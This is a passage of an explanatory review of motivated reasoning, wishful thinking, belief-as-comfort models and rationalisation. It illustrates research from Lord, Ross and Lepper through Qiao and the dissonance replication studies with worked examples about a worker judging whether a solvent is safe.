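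Beliefs about the source of information can produce even larger differences. Suppose Ana and Ruth both think the solvent is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and their employer hands out a leaflet saying it is safe. Ana thinks that managers publish whatever their tests find and that the tests are right two times out of three. She therefore considers the leaflet twice as likely if the solvent is safe, and her probability that it is safe rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Ruth has noticed that managers say nothing about harmless chemicals and print leaflets when people begin to fall ill, so she puts the chance of a leaflet at 30 per cent if the solvent is safe and 60 per cent if it is dangerous. Her probability that it is safe falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

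Ana and Ruth drew opposite conclusions from the same leaflet, though neither wanted a particular answer. Someone who knew only that Ana had a mortgage and Ruth was about to retire could easily think Ana was fooling herself.

This complicates the interpretation of a famous experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). They showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each side criticised the methods of the study it disagreed with and became more extreme after seeing both. To see which of these reactions an unbiased person might share, suppose that half of all studies are sound and give the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest are worthless and give the right answer only 50% of the time. Two people each read one alarming and one reassuring study of the solvent, knowing nothing else about either study.

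| | Starts 90% sure it is safe | Starts 10% sure it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarming study is sound | 26% | 62% |
| Chance that the reassuring study is sound | 62% | 26% |
| Belief that it is safe after both, using Bayes' rule | 90% | 10% |
| Belief after both, if the reader counts her first opinion twice | 95% | 5% |

Each reader has good reason to think that the study she disagrees with is probably worthless. But under Bayes' rule, the two studies still cancel out and neither reader changes her mind. Their opinions move further apart only if they make the mistake of counting their first opinions twice. Each reader uses her first opinion to judge the opposing study weak, treats that weakness as a separate discovery, gives the study less weight, and then combines it with the same first opinion again. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values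 affect beliefs about risk, considers this a form of confirmation bias.

In this example, it is reasonable to criticise the opposing study but not to become more extreme, though the opinions of people who distrust the researchers, as Ruth distrusts her managers, could reasonably diverge. But nobody in the example wants either conclusion to be true, so the experiment by Lord and colleagues may show people reasoning badly without showing that a wish was the cause. The participants also worked from a list of criticisms supplied by the experimenters. Before seeing it, they had all moved towards the conclusion of the first study they read, whichever side it supported.

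Jettinghoff argues that priors cannot fully explain how people judge evidence. In four studies, people criticised good evidence they disliked, but they also counted weak material, such as an anecdote or the opinion of one person with no expertise, as evidence when it favoured their side. Priors can justify part of this. The reader in the table has reason to think better of a study that fits her beliefs, and the same is true of a stranger's story. But even if a story about one healthy worker is likely to be true, it is still evidence about only one worker. To the extent that participants were judging what kind of evidence they had, their priors do not justify their answers.

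### Levy's account of misplaced trust

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, extends the argument about trust to the rejection of vaccines, evolution and climate science. Levy calls a belief bad if it conflicts with what the recognised experts think, even though the evidence, or at least the experts' opinion, is widely available to the public. Levy began the book intending to explain such beliefs as failures of rationality, but came to argue that in central cases they result from wholly rational thinking.

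Levy's argument depends on higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable other evidence is and how other people are responding to it. Hardly anyone can personally check whether a vaccine is safe, so nearly everyone relies on other people. They give more weight to those who seem expert, to several people who agree, and to those who seem to share their values. Levy thinks these habits are sensible and that believers and deniers both follow them, but the deniers have ended up with unreliable sources. Levy compares them to a visitor who gets lost because pranksters have altered the tourist office's map. The visitor read the map correctly and had no reason to suspect it.

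If Levy is right, a worker who wrongly believes that the solvent is safe may simply have trusted the foreman, older workers and a leaflet with a doctor's name on it. Teaching her to think critically would help her less than preventing people without expertise from passing as experts. Levy calls such measures epistemic engineering and accepts that they raise ethical questions, since they can look like manipulation.

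Levy's account fits large public disputes better than it fits some laboratory results. The trivia players all saw the same man answer the same questions, and his future opponents had no reason from their social surroundings to doubt him. The women in the caffeine experiment read the same article as the men. Misplaced trust also doesn't explain why people trust the sources they do. The worker might believe the foreman because he has usually been right, or because she would hate to hear what the nurse, who disagrees with him, is telling her.

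### Experiments that separate wishes from priors

It is difficult to detect a wish by comparing people's beliefs before and after they see evidence, because a wish that has the same effect both times looks just like a prior. Suppose the worker's evidence justifies even odds that the solvent is safe, but her wish doubles them, so she gives odds of 2 to 1. She then reads the alarming report, which should halve her odds, and gives even odds. Bayes' rule requires this change, and her answers match those of a colleague who has no such wish but started at 2 to 1 because of long experience.

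Researchers can rule out differences in prior knowledge by creating the desire themselves. Klein and Kunda randomly assigned participants to expect the man as a partner or an opponent. The assignment carried no information about how good he was at history, so prior knowledge cannot explain the result. Random assignment is much harder in politics, where people already have loyalties. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that most scholars now agree that studies need to manipulate the desire itself, and argues that earlier work had not done so cleanly.

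Hubeny and colleagues tried to remove the influence of prior beliefs by creating new loyalties. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they recruited more than 600 Americans and randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Any partisan bias in such groups probably comes from motivation, because the members had no earlier differences of opinion to explain it. But a loyalty a few minutes old is probably weaker than one a person grew up with, so an experiment like this could miss effects that real parties have.

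Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, used people's real political loyalties but asked a question on which their prior beliefs should make no difference. Each participant first gave a median estimate of some figure, a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A source then said the answer was higher or lower than this number, and the participant judged whether the source was truthful.

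In the simplest case, the source either always tells the truth or always lies. Suppose the worker thinks the solvent is equally likely to harm more or fewer than 20 people per thousand. A truthful source will say "above 20" if the number is above 20, and a lying source will say it if the number is below 20. Each has a probability of 1/2, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message is no evidence about whether the source is honest. If she still trusts "below 20" more than "above 20", her prior about the solvent cannot be the reason.

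Thaler found evidence of this kind of bias on immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. This also partly answers Levy's argument, since participants had no history with the source that could justify trusting one message more than the other. The test depends on people reporting their medians correctly. Suppose the worker says 20 but privately thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the number is lower. She should then give a 60 per cent chance that a source saying "below 20" is truthful, and she would look biased when she isn't. People who tone down their political views when naming a number would produce the same pattern as people who believe what they want to believe.

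Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, test for motivated reasoning using the order in which people receive information. Under Bayes' rule, order should not affect a person's final beliefs, because multiplying her odds by 2 and by 1/2 gives the same result in either order. But order can matter if one piece of information arouses a wish to believe something. In their first study, participants learned about real endorsements of ballot propositions, and the experimenters randomised which party the endorsement came from and when participants heard about it.

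Suppose a voter starts with even odds that a proposition would work. Her party's endorsement should double those odds, and an argument against the proposition should halve them. If she reads the argument before she hears of the endorsement, she ends at even odds. If she hears of the endorsement first, she may become reluctant to accept the argument and lower her odds by only a quarter. She then ends at 1 × 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, a probability of 60 per cent. Order can also matter without motivated reasoning, because people forget things and give too much weight to what they hear first. Randomising which party makes the endorsement helps separate these effects from motivated reasoning, since forgetfulness should not depend on whether the party is Democratic or Republican.

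Together with the experiment on voters who expected one candidate to win but hoped for the other, these studies are hard to explain by priors alone. The evidence that wishes influence beliefs is strongest where experimenters controlled the wish or made the prior irrelevant. It is weaker for the public controversies over which people usually accuse each other of motivated reasoning, because the wish, the prior and the trusted sources nearly always favor the same belief.

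### Feelings as evidence

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger (2024) argue that wishful thinking is compatible with Bayes' rule, although these experiments treat the two as alternatives. They propose that when people take on a goal, they begin to have feelings they did not expect and use those feelings as information. An affective prediction error is the difference between the feeling a person expected and the one they have. People with opposite goals have different feelings about the same evidence, so they can start from the same prior, apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach opposite conclusions.

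Suppose a plant asks one employee to argue for keeping a solvent and another to argue for banning it. Both read the same file and think the solvent is as likely to be safe as not. The first finds that she feels more at ease about it than she expected from such a file. If she thinks a feeling like this is 1.5 times as likely when a chemical is safe as when it is unsafe, her odds that the solvent is safe rise from 1 to 1.5, and her probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent. The second feels unexpectedly uneasy, reasons the same way, and puts the probability that it is safe at 40 per cent.

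They did the arithmetic correctly but used the wrong likelihood ratio. The first employee feels at ease because of the job she was given, and would have felt the same if the solvent were dangerous. Her feeling is therefore no better as evidence than the word of a foreman who calls every chemical safe, and its true likelihood ratio is 1. She could avoid the mistake only if she knew where the feeling came from. If Melnikoff and Strohminger are right, a person can follow Bayes' rule and still believe something because she wants to, so showing that her reasoning is Bayesian does not rule out that her wishes influenced it.

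Melnikoff and Strohminger supported the theory with five experiments. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, tried to reproduce the published results from the original data. The analysis code for the first two experiments seemed incomplete, but they reproduced those results in full after rewriting part of it. They reproduced the third experiment's results in part. The results of all three also held when they included the participants whom the original analysis had excluded for failing attention checks.

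The last two experiments were harder to check. Borghi and Shankar found no data or code for the fourth, because the folder labeled for it seemed to contain material from the fifth. They used that material to reproduce some of the fifth experiment's results, but had too little information to repeat the more complex analyses. They nevertheless call the evidence for the theory compelling. Their work gives some assurance that the published numbers for the first three experiments follow from the data, but testing whether the effect recurs requires experiments with new participants.

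### When people reason this way

Even if wishes sometimes influence beliefs, it is unclear which ones do. Kunda's definition covers any preference about the outcome, including wanting money or less work. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a narrower possibility, that preferences matter only to the extent that they involve a person's identity. A coffee drinker may resist bad news about coffee because she enjoys the drink, or because she thinks of herself as a coffee drinker and has arranged her mornings around it. Hutmacher and colleagues consider identity a good candidate for the main cause but want more research, partly because similar biases appear in simple learning tasks that have nothing to do with how people see themselves. Nobody yet knows whether the same brain processes cause both kinds of bias.

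If needing money is enough to cause motivated reasoning, anyone whose wage depends on the solvent is at risk of misjudging it, including someone who started last week and dislikes the job. If identity is necessary, the risk is greatest for a woman who has worked there for twenty years, as her mother did, and is proud of it. But she also has more experience of the solvent and more colleagues she trusts, so her opinion could differ from the newcomer's for reasons unrelated to pride.

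Hutmacher and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty about political beliefs. Some psychologists distinguish surface attitudes, such as opposition to a particular climate policy, from attitude roots, the broader worldviews and identities beneath them. If the roots matter most, more climate information may change little, and a conservative might respond better to an appeal to protect God's creation than to a critique of capitalism. But some conservatives strongly support climate policies, and gun control does not divide people in many other countries the way it divides Americans by party. A person's general outlook therefore does not reliably show what she wants to be true about a particular question. In some studies, information alone also changed people's beliefs, especially when scientists clearly agreed and people trusted them.

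## Models in which belief trades accuracy against comfort and effort

An experiment can show that a wish changed a belief without explaining why it changed the belief by that much. Some economists try to explain this with models that weigh a belief's benefits against its harms. A comforting belief can make a person feel better now but lead her into a bad decision later. In most of these models, the benefit is anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress people feel now because of what they expect to happen later. A worker who expects to stay healthy feels some pleasure now, whether or not she stays healthy.

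### Believing that a dangerous job is safe

In 1982, the economists George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model of this kind, about workers in hazardous industries. It draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people may feel after choosing one thing and giving up another. *Cognitive Dissonance Explains Certain Economic Behaviors*, an article from the free-market advocacy group FEE, explains that higher wages attract people to dangerous jobs. To escape the dissonance, they come to believe that the jobs are not dangerous, so they don't buy the safety equipment on offer. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker note that the model's workers have accurate beliefs when they choose an industry and understand that they will later play down its hazards.

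To see why someone might accept this, suppose a worker has a 10 per cent chance of developing an illness in her second year that would cost her $1,000. At the end of her first year, a $40 mask that removes the risk will go on sale. Until then she can only worry, and each percentage point of risk she believes she faces causes worry as bad for her as losing $20. Her belief lasts into the second year, when she will buy the mask only if she thinks the risk is above 4 per cent, the point at which her expected loss equals the mask's price.

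| Risk she believes in | Worry | Mask | Expected cost of illness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the truth) | $200 | $40 | $0 | $240 |
| Just over 4% | $80 | $40 | $0 | $120 |
| None | $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| None, but the law requires a mask | $0 | $40 | $0 | $40 |

Without a law, the worker is best off denying the danger completely, even though she then refuses a mask that would save her $60. She can't choose both peace of mind and the mask, because someone who thinks the job is safe won't pay for protection. A law requiring the mask gives her both, which is why Akerlof and Dickens concluded that safety legislation can make workers better off. A worker who foresaw this would support the law before taking the job, but would think it pointless afterwards because she would then believe the job was safe.

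The conclusion depends on how unpleasant worry is. If each point of risk caused her only $10 worth of worry, she would do best to believe in a risk of just over 4 per cent, and would buy the mask without a law. A regulator who sees workers refusing masks also can't easily tell whether they are denying the danger or find the masks too uncomfortable to be worth wearing. In practice, workers don't deny danger completely. Econlib's *Job Safety* describes a survey of 496 workers in which a larger share called their jobs dangerous in industries with more injuries.

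### Why a little optimism costs little

Brunnermeier and Parker ask which beliefs would give a person the highest average well-being over her life, counting how she feels about the future as well as what happens to her. They calculate this average using the true probabilities, so the harm from mistaken beliefs counts in full. Even so, they find that a person who starts with accurate beliefs can usually gain from a little optimism.

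Their reason is that the gain in anticipatory utility is "first-order", meaning roughly proportional to the amount of optimism, while the loss from worse decisions is "second-order", or roughly proportional to its square. Consider a worker deciding how many minutes a day to spend airing the workshop. With accurate beliefs, she stops when the benefit of one more minute would only just match the effort. If slight optimism leads her to skip the last minute, she loses almost nothing, because that minute was barely worth the effort. If greater optimism leads her to skip ten minutes, she loses much more than ten times as much, because the earlier minutes did more good.

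Suppose each percentage point by which she underestimates the danger gives her $1 worth of peace of mind, and her poorer decisions cost 5 cents times the square of the number of points. If she underestimates the danger by 1 point, she gains $1 and loses 5 cents. At 10 points she gains $10 and loses $5, which is the best she can do. At 20 points the loss equals the gain. If mistakes were ten times as costly, she would do best to underestimate the danger by only 1 point. The model therefore predicts more accurate beliefs where errors cost more. Brunnermeier and Parker note that weather forecasters and people who publish betting odds make very accurate predictions.

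The model also offers an explanation for why people buy lottery tickets that lose money on average. A buyer can enjoy exaggerating her small chance of a large prize. Someone betting against the ticket is already almost certain to win, so she has little room to become more optimistic. In the model, people can misjudge how likely a possible event is, but they can't believe in an impossible one, such as winning without a ticket.

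The comparison of first-order gains with second-order losses works best for decisions that people can adjust gradually, but the worker either buys the mask or doesn't. She can lower her estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to just over 4 per cent without changing that decision, so she loses nothing by being optimistic. If she lowers it slightly further, she doesn't buy the mask and loses the whole $60 it would have saved her.

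*Priors and Desires* presents a related model and gives the example of a picnic. An optimist who chooses to go becomes more confident of good weather, but if she chooses to stay home, her belief doesn't change, because she has nothing to gain from sunshine. By the same reasoning, a worker who moves from the plant floor to a distant office should become more willing to admit that the solvent is dangerous, even if she learns nothing new about it.

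If comfort has too much influence, these models can produce absurd beliefs. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* gives the example of someone whose result depends on luck and on effort she would rather avoid. If she valued optimism and nothing limited what she could believe, she would expect to succeed by luck alone and make no effort. Brunnermeier and Parker accept that one could add a penalty for beliefs that are far from reality. The model in *Wishful Thinking* includes one, which is larger when the truth would be less likely if the belief were right.

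### Forgetting bad news and avoiding it

In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) describe how people could come to hold comforting beliefs without deciding to. In their model, a person receives news, then acts and feels according to what she has retained of it, and finally learns how things turn out. Before she acts, she may misread or forget bad news. This can spare her distress and keep her working at something difficult that she would otherwise give up, but it may also lead her to persist with a hopeless or dangerous task.

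She can also avoid the news in the first place. Bénabou and Tirole cite a study in which investors checked their portfolios online much more often on days when the market was up. In two other studies, participants received some feedback on how their intelligence or looks compared with other people's. Those who then thought they ranked high were willing to pay to learn their true rank, while those who thought they ranked low were willing to pay to avoid learning it.

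Bénabou and Tirole's evidence on memory comes partly from an experiment by Chew and colleagues (2013). Participants answered four questions from an IQ test. Two months later they saw the same questions and two new ones, with the answers, and could earn money by remembering correctly how they had done. Remembering a wrong answer as correct was six times as likely as the opposite mistake. When shown a new question, 56 per cent remembered answering it correctly and 9 per cent remembered getting it wrong.

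Part of this pattern could arise even if people had no wish to think well of themselves. Someone who usually gets such questions right, and has forgotten how she did on this one, would sensibly guess that she got it right. Almost any question also looks easier when the answer is beside it. The experiment shows that memory errors favour people's opinions of themselves, but it is weaker evidence that the wish to think well of themselves causes those errors.

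Someone who knows that she forgets bad news can allow for it. Suppose a worker receives a worrying memo about a solvent in half of all years and forgets half of these memos. No memo comes in 1/2 of years, and she forgets one in 1/4 of years, so when she remembers no memo, she should be 2/3 confident that none came. This is too confident in the years when she forgot one, but it also leaves her unsure in the years when none came, when she could have been certain if she never forgot memos.

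She is 2/3 confident three-quarters of the time and has zero confidence the rest of the time, so her average confidence is 1/2, which is exactly right. Bénabou and Tirole show that if her comfort is proportional to her confidence, her gains in comfort in bad years and her losses in good years cancel out, leaving only the harm from acting on mistaken beliefs. For someone this self-aware, forgetting bad news can therefore leave her worse off overall, even though it makes her feel better each time.

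Bénabou and Tirole also suggest ways to tell motivated beliefs from the effects of limited thinking. If bias comes only from limited thinking, better-educated and more analytical people should be less biased. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies by Kahan and colleagues in which such people were more biased about climate change and gun control. But Tappin, Pennycook and Rand found little sign of this pattern, so the test may not be reliable. Anger may be a better sign of motivated belief, because a person who is merely short of time has no reason to be angry when someone offers her information, though she might be if she thought that person was lying.

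### The cost of changing one's mind

Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, combine comfort and accuracy with the effort of revising a belief. In their model, a person adopts whichever belief has the highest value of

comfort + α × accuracy − λ × distance from her prior belief

Accuracy means how well the belief explains the evidence, and α is the weight the believer gives it. The penalty for each unit of distance between her old belief and her new one is λ. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Moving from 50 to 33 per cent is a distance of about 0.06, and moving from 50 to 5 per cent is about 0.5, so a large change of mind is much harder than a small one.

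Applied to the solvent, let q be the worker's final probability that it is safe and p her prior probability. Let S be the probability of the evidence if the solvent is safe and D its probability if the solvent is dangerous. Suppose her comfort is u × q, so that it rises in proportion to her confidence. She then maximises

uq + α[q ln S + (1 − q) ln D] − λ[q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

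At the highest point, a tiny change in q makes no difference to the total, so the derivative with respect to q is zero:

u + α ln(S/D) − λ[ln(q/(1 − q)) − ln(p/(1 − p))] = 0

S/D is the likelihood ratio, and q/(1 − q) and p/(1 − p) are her posterior and prior odds. Dividing by λ, rearranging and taking exponentials gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^(α/λ) × e^(u/λ)

If α equals λ and the comfort term u is zero, the model reduces to Bayes' rule. Comfort acts like an extra piece of evidence, multiplying the person's odds by e^(u/λ) whatever the real evidence is.

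Suppose α, λ and u are all 1, and the worker starts with even odds. She reads the alarming report, which is twice as likely if the solvent is dangerous as if it is safe. Under Bayes' rule, her probability that it is safe should fall to 0.33. In the model, her odds are 1 × 1/2 × 2.72 = 1.36, a probability of about 0.58, so she ends up more confident that the solvent is safe than she was before reading the report. If the report is twenty times as likely under danger, Bayes' rule gives about 0.05 and the model about 0.12. She values comfort as much as before, but the stronger evidence outweighs it, and she concludes that the solvent is probably dangerous.

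These numbers only illustrate the formula. Hyland and Albarracin ran computer simulations and have no data on people, so their work doesn't show how large u or λ is for anyone.

The formula helps separate the effects of effort and comfort. Suppose comfort plays no part (u = 0) and changing her mind takes twice as much effort (λ = 2). The alarming report lowers her probability from 50 to only 41 per cent, and an equally strong reassuring report would raise it to only 59. Effort limits how far either report moves her, without favouring either answer. When u is above zero, making it easier to change her mind can make her less accurate. If λ falls to 0.1 while α and u stay at 1, she ends up about 96 per cent sure that the solvent is safe after the weaker alarming report, because comfort outweighs the report and she can move away from her prior with little effort.

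Hyland and Albarracin simulated two people who had the same prior and saw the same evidence but hoped for opposite answers. Their beliefs came closer together as α or λ rose, but did not necessarily become more accurate. With the numbers above, the worker would end at 58 per cent, while a colleague who hoped that the solvent was dangerous, perhaps because she was suing the company, would end at 16 per cent. If α were 10 and λ still 1, both would be more than 99 per cent sure that the solvent was dangerous after reading one weak report.

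In another simulation, a person chose between pleasant evidence that would greatly change her belief and unpleasant evidence close to what she already thought. She chose the pleasant evidence when λ was low and the unpleasant evidence when λ was high. A worker who has long expected the worst might therefore prefer another gloomy report to comforting news, because accepting the comforting news would take more effort.

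A weakness of the formula is that it counts comfort again each time a person updates. If the worker reads two of the weaker alarming reports together, she ends at about 40 per cent. If she reads them one at a time, starting the second with the belief she formed after the first, she ends at about 65 per cent. She would even grow more confident each time she heard from the foreman who calls every chemical safe. Kunda thought that people need a justification for believing what they want, but the formula does not require one. Hyland and Albarracin have not yet built time into the model.

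### Relying on a single explanation

Ana and Ruth drew opposite conclusions from the same leaflet because they had different ideas about why managers print leaflets. Another worker might find both ideas plausible. She could average what they imply, giving more weight to the idea that better explains the leaflet. Or, to save effort, she could adopt that idea and ignore the other. Qiao (2026), in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, tested whether payoffs have a different effect on people who average than on people who adopt one idea.

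Qiao asked 193 students to guess whether a computer had drawn a ball from an X urn or a Y urn. Each of two carts held one urn of each kind. The students could see the mix of balls in all four urns but not which cart the computer had used, so they had two possible explanations for the ball. In one problem, purple balls made up 70 per cent of the X urn and 25 per cent of the Y urn in the first cart, and 35 per cent of the X urn and 85 per cent of the Y urn in the second. A purple ball therefore suggested X if it came from the first cart and Y if it came from the second.

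X and Y were equally likely in this problem, so the chance of a purple ball was 47.5 per cent if the computer used the first cart and 60 per cent if it used the second. Someone who averages the two explanations correctly should put the probability of X at 49 per cent, while someone who relies only on the second cart, because it fits better, will put it at 29 per cent.

In half of the 54 tasks, participants received 5 tokens whichever urn the computer had chosen. In the other half, they received 25 tokens if it had chosen urn X and 5 if it had chosen urn Y, a difference worth about 13 cents. Their guesses could not affect the choice of urn, and a more accurate guess gave them a better chance of winning another 80 tokens.

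In Qiao's model, wanting X multiplies the odds of X under each explanation, much as comfort does in Hyland and Albarracin's model. Wanting X also makes an explanation that favours X seem to fit better. The table gives the resulting probability of X after a purple ball.

| Factor by which wanting X multiplies its odds | Averages both explanations | Relies on the one that seems to fit best |
|---|---|---|
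| 1 (no preference) | 49% | 29% |
| 1.5 | 59% | 38% |
| 2 | 66% | 85% |

A person who averages becomes steadily more confident as the preference grows. A person who relies on one explanation changes gradually until the factor reaches about 1.7, when the first cart seems to fit better than the second and her belief jumps.

Qiao used answers from the equal-pay tasks to classify 132 participants as averaging the explanations, 33 as relying on the best-fitting one, and 28 as keeping the probabilities they were given at the start. The higher payoff for X raised the reported probability of X by 1.7 percentage points overall. The increase was 8.4 points among those who relied on the best-fitting explanation and 0.5 points, small enough to be due to chance, among those who averaged.

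Relying on one explanation made estimates too low in some problems and too high in others. The bias towards X came from the payoff. Qiao's results suggest that wishes may influence people more when they simplify, because a wish too weak to change an average much can still decide which of two explanations they rely on.

But Qiao did not randomly assign people to a method, so the 33 may have differed from the rest in other ways. They gave more extreme answers even when the two carts were identical, where both methods lead to the same estimate. Their scores on reasoning tasks were not clearly different, which counts against their just being worse at reasoning. When Qiao allowed the size of errors to differ between groups, 63 people counted as relying on one explanation, and the effects fell to 4.9 points for them and 0.1 for those who averaged.

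Qiao also did not ask participants which cart they had in mind, so the jump between explanations is an inference. The model implies that the payoff should have more effect in problems where a weaker preference is enough to cause the jump. The estimates were consistent with this, but not clearly enough to rule out chance. An experimenter could test whether simplifying makes people more biased by randomly assigning participants to either average the explanations or pick one.

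### How a payoff could affect a belief

An obvious objection to all these models is that nobody chooses what to believe. If someone offered the worker $1,000 to believe the solvent was milk, she could not, however much she needed the money.

Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the process is unconscious. They suggest that people may start out too optimistic about a problem, then think harder about it if a mistake would have serious consequences. On this account, a tired parent could remain too hopeful because she never does the harder thinking. Her tiredness explains why she doesn't correct her optimism, but not why she was optimistic in the first place.

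Bénabou and Tirole argue that payoffs can influence what a person notices, how she interprets it and what she remembers, without her ever choosing the belief that results. They cite an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which pairs of participants read the same file on a lawsuit over a traffic accident and earned money for accurately predicting the judge's decision. The two sides made very different predictions when participants knew which side they would represent before reading the file, but the gap was much smaller when they learned this only afterwards. The payoffs were the same either way, so much of the gap must have come from how participants read the file.

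A person often needs only a hint that news is bad to avoid it. The investors could see that the market was down without looking up their own losses, and a worker can stop reading a report at the word "tumour" without learning what the researchers found.

Attention and memory can't easily explain Qiao's result, because participants had the ball and the contents of the urns in front of them. The payoff must have affected how they used this information or what they chose to report. Payoffs don't always have an effect. Qiao describes an experiment by Barron (2021) in which people with money at stake followed Bayes' rule fairly closely on average and did not respond significantly more to good news than to bad. But in another, by Mayraz (2011), participants were randomly assigned to be "farmers" or "bakers" and forecast the price at which they would later trade. Each group's forecasts leaned towards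 the price that would benefit it.

If payoffs influence belief mainly through attention and memory, models that let people adopt any belief overstate how freely people can choose what they believe. A worker can skip a report or forget a memo, but would find it much harder to ignore a colleague collapsing beside her.

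## Rationalisation: finding reasons after the choice

A wish can affect how people answer a question they are still considering, but people also look for reasons after they have acted. Rationalisation means producing beliefs and desires that would have made an action reasonable, after choosing it on other grounds. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, describes this as the reverse of rational action, in which a person works out what to do from what she already believes and wants. A person who rationalises often adopts the beliefs and desires she has produced.

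### Applying the definition

Suppose the worker stays at the plant because her family needs the pay, and a month later believes that the solvent is harmless. If she came to believe this because it makes staying look sensible, she has rationalised. Staying for the pay may have been a good decision, but the belief is still a rationalisation, because the solvent's safety played no part in the decision and she has learned nothing new about it. If she had read two reassuring reports in the meantime, they might have changed her mind.

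If she had formed the belief while deciding whether to ask for a transfer, she would have been using motivated reasoning on an open question. It can be hard to tell when a question stops being open. In a commentary published with Cushman's article, Jonathan Ellis and Eric Schwitzgebel describe Dana, who gets $20 in change at a newsstand instead of $1. She tells herself that such a careless cashier shouldn't be selling newspapers, and that he sold her a damp one last week, so she keeps the money. These excuses only make her feel better if she had already decided to keep it, but they helped her decide if she would otherwise have handed it back. Ellis and Schwitzgebel count both cases as rationalisation, and Cushman agrees that people often find their reasons before they act.

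Confabulation is sincerely giving a false account, often to fill a gap in what one knows about oneself. The worker confabulates if she says, and believes, that she stayed because she thought the solvent was safe. She can also rationalise without confabulating, for example if she remembers that she stayed for the money but believes that the solvent has luckily turned out to be harmless.

If a woman tells her sister that a solvent is harmless but doesn't believe it, she is only making an excuse. Her behaviour when nobody is watching, such as whether she puts on gloves, is better evidence of what she believes than what she says.

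### Explaining choices one did not make

Choice-blindness experiments test how well people know their own reasons. A participant chooses between two options, and the experimenter secretly switches them and asks her to explain why she chose the one she had turned down. In another commentary on Cushman's article, Philip Pärnamets, Petter Johansson and Lars Hall report that participants often fail to notice the switch and then give detailed, coherent reasons for a choice they never made.

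Those reasons can't have led to the choice, since the participant chose the other option. A fluent and sincere explanation is therefore weak evidence that someone knows why she acted. Still, the worker who says she stayed for the pay may be right, especially if she went through her bills before deciding.

Participants who accept and defend a switched answer may move towards it in later choices. Researchers have found such shifts in political attitudes as well. But some participants defend the switched answer and later return to their original choice. Others accept the switch but say they have no idea why they chose as they did. People evidently differ in how readily they find reasons and in whether they come to believe them.

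### Cognitive dissonance

Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance is the best-known explanation of why people come to believe the reasons they find after a choice. On this theory, a conflict between what a person thinks and what she has done is unpleasant, and she wants to end it. She can't undo the action, so she changes her mind about it.

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid people either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that a boring task was interesting. Those paid $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20. According to cognitive dissonance theory, $20 was reason enough to tell the lie, while people paid $1 could feel better only by deciding that the task wasn't so boring.

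By this reasoning, a worker who stays for a high wage has less need to believe the solvent is harmless than one who stays for slightly more than she could earn elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with how Akerlof and Dickens use the theory, in which higher wages attract workers who then deny the danger.

Later researchers usually varied how free participants felt instead of how much they earned. In a typical study, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter reminds some of them that taking part is voluntary and tells the others to write. Students who feel they had a choice can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote, so the theory predicts that they will move further towards the position they defended than the others will. Psychologists call this method induced compliance.

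Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) based *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper. That experiment had 30 participants, ten in each group, and found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. The average in reviews of similar studies is between about 0.5 and 0.8. Small groups give unreliable estimates, and the size of the effect was another reason to doubt it.

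The new study had 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Most wrote about raising tuition fees, though one laboratory in Iran used a plan to hold classes at six in the morning. After being told they were free to refuse, 1,891 participants wrote in favour of the unpopular policy, while 1,725 were instructed to do so. The other 1,282 were also free to refuse, but wrote a neutral essay. Nearly all the laboratories had asked about participants' attitudes at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much each person's attitude changed.

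Vaidis and colleagues found no significant difference in attitude between participants who had a choice and those who did not. Such a difference was the main prediction, and they had far more than the 1,760 participants they had calculated they needed to test it. Attitudes did differ between participants who wrote for the policy and those who wrote the neutral essay.

Defending a position therefore seems to change people's attitudes, but dissonance may not be the reason. Someone who spends ten minutes thinking of arguments for higher fees may find a few convincing. Vaidis and colleagues think the students who were told to write may also have felt uneasy about what they had written, in which case dissonance could still play a part. But the feeling of having chosen would then matter much less than sixty years of experiments had suggested. Sleegers (2024) adds in *When Replication Fails* that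 many other dissonance studies had too few participants to give reliable results.

In a second common method, called free choice, people rate several objects, choose between two they rated about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate everything again. They usually rate the chosen object higher than before and the rejected one lower. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* reports that researchers have raised many concerns about whether this method is valid. One concern is that ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman slightly prefers the toaster but happens to rate both objects 5 out of 10. She will probably choose the toaster, and if she rates it 6 the next day, she may only be reporting her preference more accurately.

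Sharot and colleagues (2010) avoided this problem by assigning the choices. They asked participants to pick between nonsense words that supposedly concealed two holiday destinations, then told them at random which destination they had picked. Someone told that she had unconsciously chosen Greece over Thailand liked Greece more afterwards. Her earlier preferences can't explain the change, but it averaged less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale.

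### Cushman's explanation of what rationalisation is for

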